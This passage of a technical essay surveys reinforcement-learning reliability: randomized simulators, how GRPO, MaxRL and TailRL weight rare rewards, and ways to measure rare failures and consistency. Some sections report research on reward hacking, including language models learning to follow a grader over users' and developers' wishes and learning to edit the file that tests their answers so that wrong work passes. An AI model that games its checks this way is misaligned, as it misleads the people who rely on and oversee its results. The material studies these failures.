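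The worst tenth of rollouts can differ from the worst tenth of environments. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time in each of ten environments, and another always succeeds in nine and always fails in the tenth. A success returns 100 points and a failure 0. One tenth of rollouts fail under either policy, so the worst tenth of rollouts averages 0 for both. But in its worst environment, the first policy averages 90 and the second averages 0. To find the worst environments, the learner has to run the policy several times in every environment it tries, so it can try fewer environments with the same amount of computation.

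Evidence from real robots supports randomization. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI researchers trained a robotic hand in simulation to rotate a block to a series of target positions. They varied friction, motor behaviour, delays, sensor noise and the block's size, among other things. They then ran each policy ten times on the real hand and counted consecutive successes, up to 50.

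| Training | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 18.8 | 13 | 1–50 |
| Without randomized physics | 3.5 | 2 | 1–7 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |

Even the best of these policies was inconsistent. One of its ten trials accounted for more than a quarter of its total successes, and the worst trial ended after a single rotation. Ten trials are enough to show that randomization helped, but they give only a rough estimate of how often the hand fails early.

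In 2019, OpenAI replaced the manually chosen ranges with an algorithm that widens a range whenever the policy does well at its edge. In ten attempts to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, the resulting policy completed at least half of the required moves six times and all of them twice. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges never got halfway.

Measuring how a real robot differs from its simulation can work better than guessing the differences. In *ASAP*, Tairan He, Jiawei Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a humanoid robot in simulation, recorded the robot's movements in the real world, and used the differences to learn a correction for the simulator. After further training in the corrected simulator, the policy followed the intended motions more accurately. In their comparisons, their method had lower tracking errors than domain randomization.

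A policy with memory can adapt to its environment, but its memory can mislead it if conditions change midway. A robot that learned in the morning to avoid a crowd on the north side may keep avoiding that side after the crowd has moved south. Run and Ding (2026) argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that a high average return or success on new tasks does not establish that an agent can handle such changes. They recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a shift and whether it stops relying on outdated experience.

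### What varied training teaches

Developers of language models also train on varied tasks, hoping the model will learn skills that carry over to new ones. But training can also spread an undesirable strategy that works in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which the model thinks about how its work will be graded and acts to get a high grade. A model can also earn high rewards without considering the grader, for example by learning a separate good habit for each task.

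*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, explains the reasoning with a toy model. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts in which the model reasons about reward, $x$ the average reward of those rollouts, and $y$ the average reward of the others. In its simplest form, selection follows the replicator equation from evolutionary theory:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(x-y).$$

Reward-seeking spreads as long as $x$ exceeds $y$, but $y$ catches up as the model practises a task and its ordinary skill improves. The outcome depends on whether reward-seeking becomes common before then. Variety in the training environments matters because reward-seeking learned in one environment may carry over to others, unlike a habit specific to one task.

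Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1% of rollouts with an advantage of 0.2, and the advantage shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.1t}$ after $t$ units of training on a task. In a single environment, reward-seeking levels off at about 7% of rollouts. Now suppose there are 20 environments, and each increase in reward-seeking in one carries over to every other at a tenth of its strength. If the model trains on each environment until the advantage disappears, the share reaches about 77%.

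If the model divides a fixed training budget among the 20 environments, this effect takes time to appear. The share reaches only about 9% with 100 units of training and about 76% with 1,000 units, compared with 7% for 1,000 units in one environment. Variety therefore lets reward-seeking spread between tasks here, but it also leaves less practice for each task-specific skill.

In simulations of the essay's fuller model, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to take over, following an approximate power law. This result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and transferring between environments at least as well as task-specific skills. The essay also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not improve the reward-seeking rollouts, which it calls unrealistic, and it does not test the model on real training runs.

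Van der Weij and colleagues formalize this kind of argument in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They report that experiments with several training pipelines and models support the framework. Such measurements could help developers identify which part of training causes an unwanted trait.

Separate evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of training and taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preferences was 33% in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and 86% after training that taught it to exploit flaws in its rewards.

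The increase may depend on the model or its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Neither study isolates the effect of environment variety. A direct test would keep the amount of training constant, change only the number of environments, and measure reward-seeking in each model.

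Even if the prediction is correct, varied training need not favour reward-seeking over other general strategies. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Developers can try to use the same mechanism to spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science, education and other areas. They tested whether these traits carry over to situations outside the training data.

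Training in varied simulators protects a policy only against differences in the properties that vary among them. If 1,000 simulators have different friction but the same scoring error, a policy that exploits the error scores well in all of them, so training on the tenth where it scores worst will not remove the exploit.

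## Seeking rare high rewards on purpose in language models

Depending on rare outcomes is a weakness in a policy that gets one attempt. But a programmer can ask a language model for 100 versions of a program, test them all and keep the fastest one that works. The other 99 cost only computing time. This programmer cares about best-of-k, the expected reward of the best among $k$ independent rollouts. When each reward is 1 or 0, best-of-k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, also called pass@k. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, then

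$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training lowers the 1% to zero, the single-attempt rate hardly changes, but the chance of solving the question in 100 attempts falls from 63% to zero.

### How GRPO weights answers

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of $N$ answers to the same question, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

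$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of 16 answers is correct, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}/16$, so the correct answer's advantage is

$$\frac{15/16}{\sqrt{15}/16}=\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9.$$

Each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If eight answers are correct, each of them gets only 1.

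GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. But if 15 of the 16 answers are correct, their advantages also add up to 3.9, so the method gives as much weight to a question the model has nearly mastered. If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero, which happens in 98% of groups for a question the model solves once in 1,000 attempts.

### Does training on average reward lose rare answers?

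Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given enough attempts, language models can solve at least as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to train a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. Both methods raised the single-attempt success rate, but pass@k fell far below that of the starting model. GRPO also reduced pass@k at large $k$ in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

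This loss does not always occur. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model on a million different mazes without repeating any, GRPO and RLOO both improved on the starting model. However, after training, the success rate with several attempts was barely higher than with one. The researchers suspect that a large share of easy questions contributes to the loss in other settings, because GRPO gives a question more weight as its success rate approaches 1.

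Another explanation is that questions share the network's parameters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that training on a question where a particular answer is correct tends to make that answer more likely on all questions, while training on a question where it is wrong tends to make it less likely. When all 16 answers to a question fail, that question provides no training signal, so its success rate changes only through training on other questions. If that training lowers the rate, the question provides no signal to counteract the drop.

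### Maximizing the logarithm of the success rate

The method of Tajwar and colleagues, MaxRL, maximizes the average of $\log p$ over questions instead of the average of $p$. Since the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p/p$, a question solved once in 1,000 attempts gets 500 times the weight of one solved half the time. The logarithm also has a direct link to repeated attempts:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

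Ordinary training keeps only the first term of this sum, pass@1. To estimate more terms, MaxRL averages the learning signal over the $K$ correct answers in a group instead of over all $N$ answers. This gives an unbiased estimate of the first $N$ terms, or of the first $N-1$ when the algorithm subtracts a baseline to reduce noise. Generating more answers therefore adds terms to the objective, whereas in ordinary training it only makes the estimate more precise. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) generalizes the coefficients $1/k$ while keeping this match between the objective and its estimate.

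The table adds up the advantages of all the correct answers in a group of 16.

| Correct answers | RLOO | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1 |

When rewards are either 1 or 0, all three methods push the success rate on any single question in the same direction on average. They differ only in how much weight they give each question.

On the school problems, MaxRL learned more slowly than GRPO and RLOO, which peaked after about 10 passes, but it overtook them after about 30. It also kept pass@k above the starting model's for much of training. Across the two larger models and four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the starting model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. Its single-attempt results were similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect check to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times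 fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same success rate.

### From success to degrees of reward

MaxRL needs a reward that is either 1 or 0. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to graded rewards by treating every possible reward as a pass mark. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that an answer scores above $\tau$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The expected reward is the area under this curve, and the new method, TailRL, maximizes the area under its logarithm:

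$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J=\int_0^1\log p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The best of $k$ answers scores above $\tau$ with probability $1-(1-p(\tau))^k$, and integrating this over $\tau$ gives best-of-k. Applying the series for the logarithm at every pass mark then gives

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\text{best-of-}k-1}{k}, \qquad \nabla J=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{best-of-}k.$$

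The designer therefore does not have to decide in advance how many attempts users will make.

In training, the algorithm goes through all the pass marks and divides one unit of credit per unit of reward equally among the answers that exceed each mark. If the sorted rewards are $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(N)}$, the weights are

$$\omega_{(i)}=\omega_{(i-1)}+\frac{r_{(i)}-r_{(i-1)}}{N-i+1}, \qquad \omega_{(0)}=r_{(0)}=0.$$

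For example, if four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, all four exceed every mark below 0.2, so each gets 0.2/4 = 0.05. Only the best answer exceeds the marks from 0.2 to 1.0, so it also gets the remaining 0.8, for a total of 0.85. Its weight is 17 times that of each other answer, although its reward is five times as large. Subtracting the average weight of 0.25 gives advantages of −0.2 for the three ordinary answers and 0.6 for the best one.

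The weights always add up to the highest reward in the group. The theory assumes that a given answer always gets the same score, so a high score reflects something the model did. If scores depend partly on luck, the method gives most of the credit to the luckiest answer.

### Mazes, boxes, clicks and programs

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on tasks where high rewards were possible but rare. In the maze task, a small model writes out a path through a 17-by-17 maze. It gets partial credit for approaching the goal and full credit only for a shortest path. The starting models found a shortest path in 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts. TailRL learned the task from the weakest starting models, while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably. All three methods learned well from the stronger ones.

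TailRL still needs to find a success before it can learn from one. The researchers varied the number of attempts per maze for a model that initially found a shortest path in 0.024% of attempts. With 16 attempts at each of 256 mazes, such a model finds about one shortest path per training step, and TailRL learned. With four attempts per maze, the model finds one about every four steps, and TailRL too stayed near the bottom.

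In a localization task, a network draws a box around an object in a photograph. The reward is the area this box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. TailRL with 16 attempts per image did better than GRPO and RLOO with 1,024. On the hardest images, its average reward was 0.49, compared with about 0.30 for the other two.

In an interface task, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had to click on the right element of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO had similar success rates with one attempt, but TailRL needed only eight attempts with the smaller model, and four with the larger, to match RLOO with 1,024. These figures come from one training run per method.

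The last task was to make C++ programs faster. A rewrite that fails any test gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets its speed-up, so copying the original program earns 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Training with GRPO or RLOO taught the model to copy the original. More than 98% of its programs were correct, but the average reward settled just below 1, and the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs, but its average reward was 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

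The weighting rule shows how this can happen. Suppose 11 of 16 rewrites are wrong, four are copies and one is five times as fast. RLOO gives each copy an advantage of +0.47, so copying becomes more common. TailRL gives each copy a weight of 0.2 and the fast program a weight of 4.2. The average weight over all 16 rewrites is 0.31, so the copies have a negative advantage.

GRPO and RLOO are designed to maximize average reward, but in the code task they missed an attainable policy with almost three times their average. They converged on a safe option too early, like the learner who gives up on a good gamble before its first win. These results support using TailRL to find better policies, even when only the average reward matters. TailRL was still improving when training stopped, so it might exceed 2.92 with more training.

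### The cost to single attempts

A policy can have a better upper tail without a better average. Suppose a model can give a safe answer that always scores 0.5 or a bold one that scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The table shows the best policy for each objective.

| Objective | Bold answers | Average reward | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TailRL, groups of 16 | 30% | 0.38 | 0.69 |
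| TailRL, unlimited group size | 56% | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-16 | 88% | 0.15 | 0.87 |

The last row is the objective of PKPO (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), which trains on best-of-$k$ with a fixed $k$. It suits users who know how many attempts they will make, but it has the lowest average here. In the localization task, PKPO's best result from 1,024 attempts matched TailRL's, but its average was clearly lower. In the mazes, PKPO improved even the weakest starting models, but its single-attempt success rate stayed below TailRL's.

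Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measured this trade-off by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to maximize pass@8 on mathematics problems. Over five runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% on average, while single-attempt success fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

Any change that raises pass@8 on a question also raises the single-attempt success rate on it, so the two measures can conflict only when a change helps some questions and hurts others. Training for pass@k gives each question the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=8$, this is 5.6 for a question the model solves 5% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. If learning the hard question makes the model worse at the easy one, the objective does almost nothing to correct this. MaxRL gives the easy question a weight of about 1.1, which may explain why it avoided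 this loss in the mathematics tests. Barakat and colleagues point out that single attempts still matter when time or money is short, or when there is no reliable way to check answers.

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) reward variety directly in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm scores a set of four rollouts by multiplying their average return by a measure of how much they differ, and gives all four the same advantage. An unusual attempt that fails can therefore become more likely if it appears alongside successful ones. In small grid worlds, this raised the success rate and pass@k. The full method has to restart the environment from intermediate states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

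### Exploits are rare high rewards too

A flaw in the check also gives the model a rare way to earn a high reward, and average-reward training can amplify it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the file that tests its answer. The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. The models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning with GRPO, but two of them cheated in more than 96% of the final tests. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, hardly ever cheated. When the researchers skipped the example solutions, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

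GRPO thus turned a rare behaviour into the usual one, although it can also lose rare correct answers. One likely reason for the difference is that the same edit to the test file works on every problem, while a correct answer to a hard problem usually works only on that problem. Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model, 64 multiplication questions and a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each question. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one question. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, though results varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

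More attempts also help a model find exploits. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when at least half of the answers were exploits. This happened earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. The timing also depended on the initial rate of exploits, the order of the problems and the learning rate.

Giving hard questions more weight could make a flawed check more harmful. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. For a question the model solves 90% of the time, only about 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong. For a question it solves once in 1,000 attempts, 91% are wrong. With groups of 16, MaxRL gives the hard question about 13 times the weight of the easy one, so the model learns more from the question whose accepted answers are mostly wrong. The MaxRL and TailRL experiments used exact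 or nearly exact checks, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

Rare exploits do not always take over. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which correctness fell during training when exploits were common at the start, but kept rising when they were rare. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), switching from a grader that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time to one that agreed 92% of the time reduced exploitation but did not end it. The type of error also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checks while an exact check scored every answer. One overly lenient check lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and another did more damage.

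### When the best attempt is the one that counts

The case against averages concerned people who must accept the result of a single rollout. Someone with one attempt will almost certainly do better with policy A, which returns about 10, than with policy B, which returns 911 once in 100 rollouts and otherwise 1. If they can make two attempts and keep the better result, B's expected result rises to about 19, while A's stays at about 10.

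This advantage depends on failures carrying only a small penalty. If each failure loses 10 points, 100 attempts with B lose about 990 points, more than the 578 that the best attempt earns on average. A gambler in the coin-toss game or a robot in a dangerous crowd cannot discard a bad attempt, because the gambler's losses and the robot's damage carry over to the next one.

The person choosing the best result also has to be able to recognize it. If B's 911 is a scoring error, a single rollout has a 1% chance of containing the error, but someone who runs B 100 times and keeps the highest score has a 63% chance of picking it.

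## Measuring reliability

Developers can measure a policy's reliability by running it many times, retraining it with new random seeds, and testing it under different conditions.

### Runs without a failure

A developer can check whether a policy depends on rare large returns by comparing its mean return with its median and lower quantiles, and by calculating how much of the total return came from the best 1% of rollouts. Policy B has a rare return of 911. Its median and 10% quantile are both 1, far below its mean of about 10, and the best 1% of its rollouts supply 90% of the total. For policy A, whose returns lie between 9 and 11, the best 1% supply only 1.1%.

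This comparison fails if the rare outcome never occurs during the test. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent rollout. The chance of $n$ rollouts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ rollouts without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 rollouts, we need 3,000 rollouts without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs. If the delivery robot completes 100 trips through the crowd without a failure, its failure rate per trip could still be 3%.

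The rule assumes that the test conditions match those in use and that the policy stays the same. If engineers retrain the policy after a failure, they must restart the count. The rule also bounds only how often failures happen, not how bad they are. After 3,000 rollouts without a disaster, a loss of a million points could still occur once in 1,000 rollouts and lower the mean by 1,000 points.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

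Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for the change. If $P(x)$ is the probability of conditions $x$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ is their probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{rollout } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the robot's route is icy on one day in 1,000, and the robot fails on 10% of icy days and never otherwise. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, and estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million ordinary rollouts. If a simulator makes half the days icy, each failure gets a weight of 0.002, and about 1,900 rollouts give the same precision.

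The developer has to know which conditions are dangerous, because if the test accidentally makes one of them rarer than it is in normal use, the few failures that occur under that condition get very large weights and dominate the estimate.

Adversarial search uses an optimizer to look for conditions that make the policy fail, and it can find dangerous ones that nobody suspected. For example, a robot might fall only with one combination of floor, load and lighting, with ten options for each. Random testing finds this combination once in 1,000 tries on average. If each of the three settings makes the robot less steady, a search that varies one setting at a time needs at most 30 tries. The search loses this advantage if the robot stays steady until all three are present.

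A search for failures does not measure how often they would happen in normal use. The rule of three does not apply to a search that finds none, because the conditions it tries are not a random sample of normal conditions. Developers can search for dangerous conditions first and then use importance sampling to estimate how often those conditions cause failures.

### Comparing training runs

Current practice for comparing training algorithms developed largely from two papers. One of them, by Chan and colleagues in 2019, proposed metrics that include measures of instability within a training run. One metric averages the worst drops from one evaluation to the next. Another uses the drawdown, which is how far performance has fallen below its earlier peak. On simulated robots, soft actor-critic and a related algorithm, TD3, had the best median performance. Soft actor-critic was more reliable than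 TD3 on every metric during training, but the finished policies of both varied more between rollouts than those of most other algorithms.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how much chance affects published comparisons of algorithms. Researchers usually train each algorithm only 3 to 10 times because training is expensive. The team trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the results. They found that reliable comparisons of median scores needed about 50 to 100 runs. Some published comparisons also used inconsistent scoring. One algorithm, CURL, had appeared better than an older algorithm, DER, but CURL's published scores used the maximum reached during evaluation. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

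Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all scores, with a bootstrap confidence interval. To compute the interval, researchers repeatedly resample the runs for each game with replacement, recalculate the interquartile mean each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote" and also recommends bootstrap intervals, with a correction when researchers compare many algorithms.

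The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision, but it discards the tails. For policy B, the interquartile mean is 1 when each score is a single rollout and about 8.2 when each score is an average of 100 rollouts, still below the true mean of 10.1. The bootstrap can also miss rare failures, because it only resamples existing runs. If one training run in five produces a useless policy, a set of three runs will include no such failure about half the time, and resampling those runs cannot reveal it.

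Another way to assess training is to count how many different policies it can produce. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm $k$-list replicable if, with high probability, it returns a policy from a fixed list of $k$ good ones. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, existing algorithms can return exponentially many policies. Their algorithm needs a list of order $S^2AH^2$, and they prove that when accuracy requirements are strict enough, any algorithm needs a list of at least order $SAH$. Their algorithm treats actions with nearly equal estimated values as ties and takes the first in a fixed order, so small errors in the estimates seldom change the choice. However, it needs much more data to make failure very unlikely.

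### When one update ruins a policy

Even within one training run, two policies with the same return can differ in how easily a single update lowers that return. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied the return landscape, which assigns a return to every setting of a policy's parameters. They took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot from different stages of training with three algorithms. They computed 1,000 alternative updates for each policy, each from a different batch of data, and measured the return after applying each one separately. The policies and the simulator were deterministic, so the returns varied only because of the updates.

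Policies with similar average returns had very different spreads of returns. For some, up to about 10% of single updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. In walking and running tasks, the damaged policies usually moved almost exactly like the successful ones until a sudden misstep, after which the robot fell or got stuck.

Rahn and colleagues also found that blending the parameters of two policies from the same training run rarely caused performance to collapse, whereas blending policies from different runs often did. It may therefore be possible to turn an unstable policy into a stable one without losing performance along the way. They tried to do this by rejecting any update that lowered the CVaR of the returns after further possible updates. Within 40 updates, this reduced the risk of large drops more than ordinary training did, but testing each update requires many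 extra rollouts.

The training algorithm may affect this fragility. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far random changes can move a policy's parameters before the policy can no longer do its task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which try random parameter changes and move towards those that score well, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies trained with PPO did, depending on how the researchers defined failure at the task.

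Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, try to steady PPO without testing every update. They train a critic $Z$ that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and subtract a penalty for its kurtosis from the advantage:

$$\hat A_t \leftarrow \hat A_t - w\,\mathrm{Kurt}\big(Z(s_t)\big).$$

A second version uses skewness, which measures asymmetry. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after a single update, averaged over ten training runs. The correlation is between variation in the critic's estimates and variation in the actual returns under ordinary PPO.

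| Task | Correlation | PPO | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D, with similar returns, but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps when the critic tracks the returns poorly. Four tasks are too few to establish this, and the penalty's benefit differed greatly between Ant and Hopper even though the correlation between critic and returns was almost the same.

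It is also unclear why the method works. As written, the penalty depends only on the state, so it lowers the advantage of every action in that state equally. In a plain policy gradient, a term like this cancels out on average, so the benefit may come from how the penalty interacts with PPO's clipping or how it affects the noise in the updates.

### Changing one component at a time

A policy that passes these tests may still fail when conditions change. Wibowo and colleagues tested learning agents in their grid world by changing the starting states, transitions, rewards, observations or policy implementation, one at a time. To change the implementation, they rounded the network's outputs before the agent chose an action. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), PPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, for 400 episodes, introducing the change after episode 250 and letting the agents keep learning.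 They ran each setting five times.

They measured performance as the success rate over the preceding 50 episodes. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ be its average over the last 50 episodes before the change and $Z_{\text{post}}$ its average over the $H=150$ episodes after it. $Z_{\min}$ is the lowest value after the change, $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the final value, and $T$ is the number of episodes the agent takes to recover to 90% success. If performance never falls below $Z_{\text{pre}}$ or never falls below 90%, $T$ is zero. If the agent needs to recover but does not, $T$ is 150. The shift adaptation score combines these measurements:

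$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} - \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{post}}-Z_{\text{pre}}),$$

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\frac{T}{H}\,\big(1-(Z_{\text{end}}-Z_{\min})\big)\,(1-Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and slow recovery lowers it. The table gives the average success rate after each change, with the score in brackets.

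| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (before the change) | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Observations | 44% (0.53) | 56% (0.58) | 76% (0.73) |
| Transitions | 80% (0.84) | 59% (0.45) | 46% (0.39) |
| Starting states | 55% (0.45) | 72% (0.72) | 59% (0.57) |
| Policy implementation | 87% (0.76) | 82% (0.74) | 81% (0.78) |
| Rewards | 75% (0.66) | 63% (0.61) | 68% (0.54) |

No algorithm was best under every change. DQN was the most robust to moving obstacles, which hurt PPO most, while PPO was the most robust to the displaced view, which hurt DQN most. A test that changed only one component would therefore have favoured the algorithm most robust to that change. But the results varied widely across the five runs, and several differences between algorithms were small compared with that variation.

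PPO's success rate rose after two of the changes because it was still learning. It would have risen further without them, since every changed setting did worse than an unchanged control. The score, $Z_{\text{final}}$, also depends on earlier success. After the observation change, DQN succeeded 44% of the time and A2C 56%, but both score 0.64 because DQN had done better before the change.

Wibowo and colleagues separately report the immediate effect of each change, as the difference between the last value before it and the first value after it. This measure is not very informative here because each value averages 50 episodes, so one new episode can move the average by at most 2 percentage points, however harmful the change is.

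They also reanalysed published tests of policies that had finished training and could not adapt. PPO's return on a simulated running robot fell by 84% with random noise in its observations, but by only 34% with the same amount of noise in its actions. In tests with a robotic hand, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its performance under large colour changes and 81% under large camera changes. Another method, SGQN, lost 64% under the colour changes and 43% under the camera changes. These figures are approximate because the researchers read the original performance off published graphs. They also classified eleven earlier robustness studies, none of which had changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

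### Success once or every time

For language models, repeated attempts can measure either the best a model can do or how consistently it does it. If a model solves a question with probability 0.9 on each independent attempt, its chances over eight attempts are

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-0.1^8 = 0.99999999, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = 0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

Someone who relies on every answer needs the second number. Both numbers would instead be 90% for a model that solves the same 90% of questions on every attempt.

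*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of success with 544 simple questions about text and images. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved each original. The researchers collected six answers per question from each of 18 models to estimate the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The last column of the table shows what this chance would be if all attempts at all questions were independent and equally likely to succeed.

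| Model | Single attempt | All 4 attempts at a question | All 16 attempts in a family | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Each model in the table succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on at least 98.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than 7 percentage points on single attempts but by 29 on complete consistency. All five models were more consistent than they would have been if their errors were independent, because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from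 questions it sometimes got right.

Repeating one question would miss many failures. Among the 12 most consistent models, most question families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while there were few errors on the other three.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these rates do not describe easy questions in general. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. Refusals count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency from 67.4% to 63.0%.

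More reasoning mainly improved consistency. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for complete families rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort, while its chance of at least one success stayed close to 100%. The gain was much smaller on questions about images, and visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

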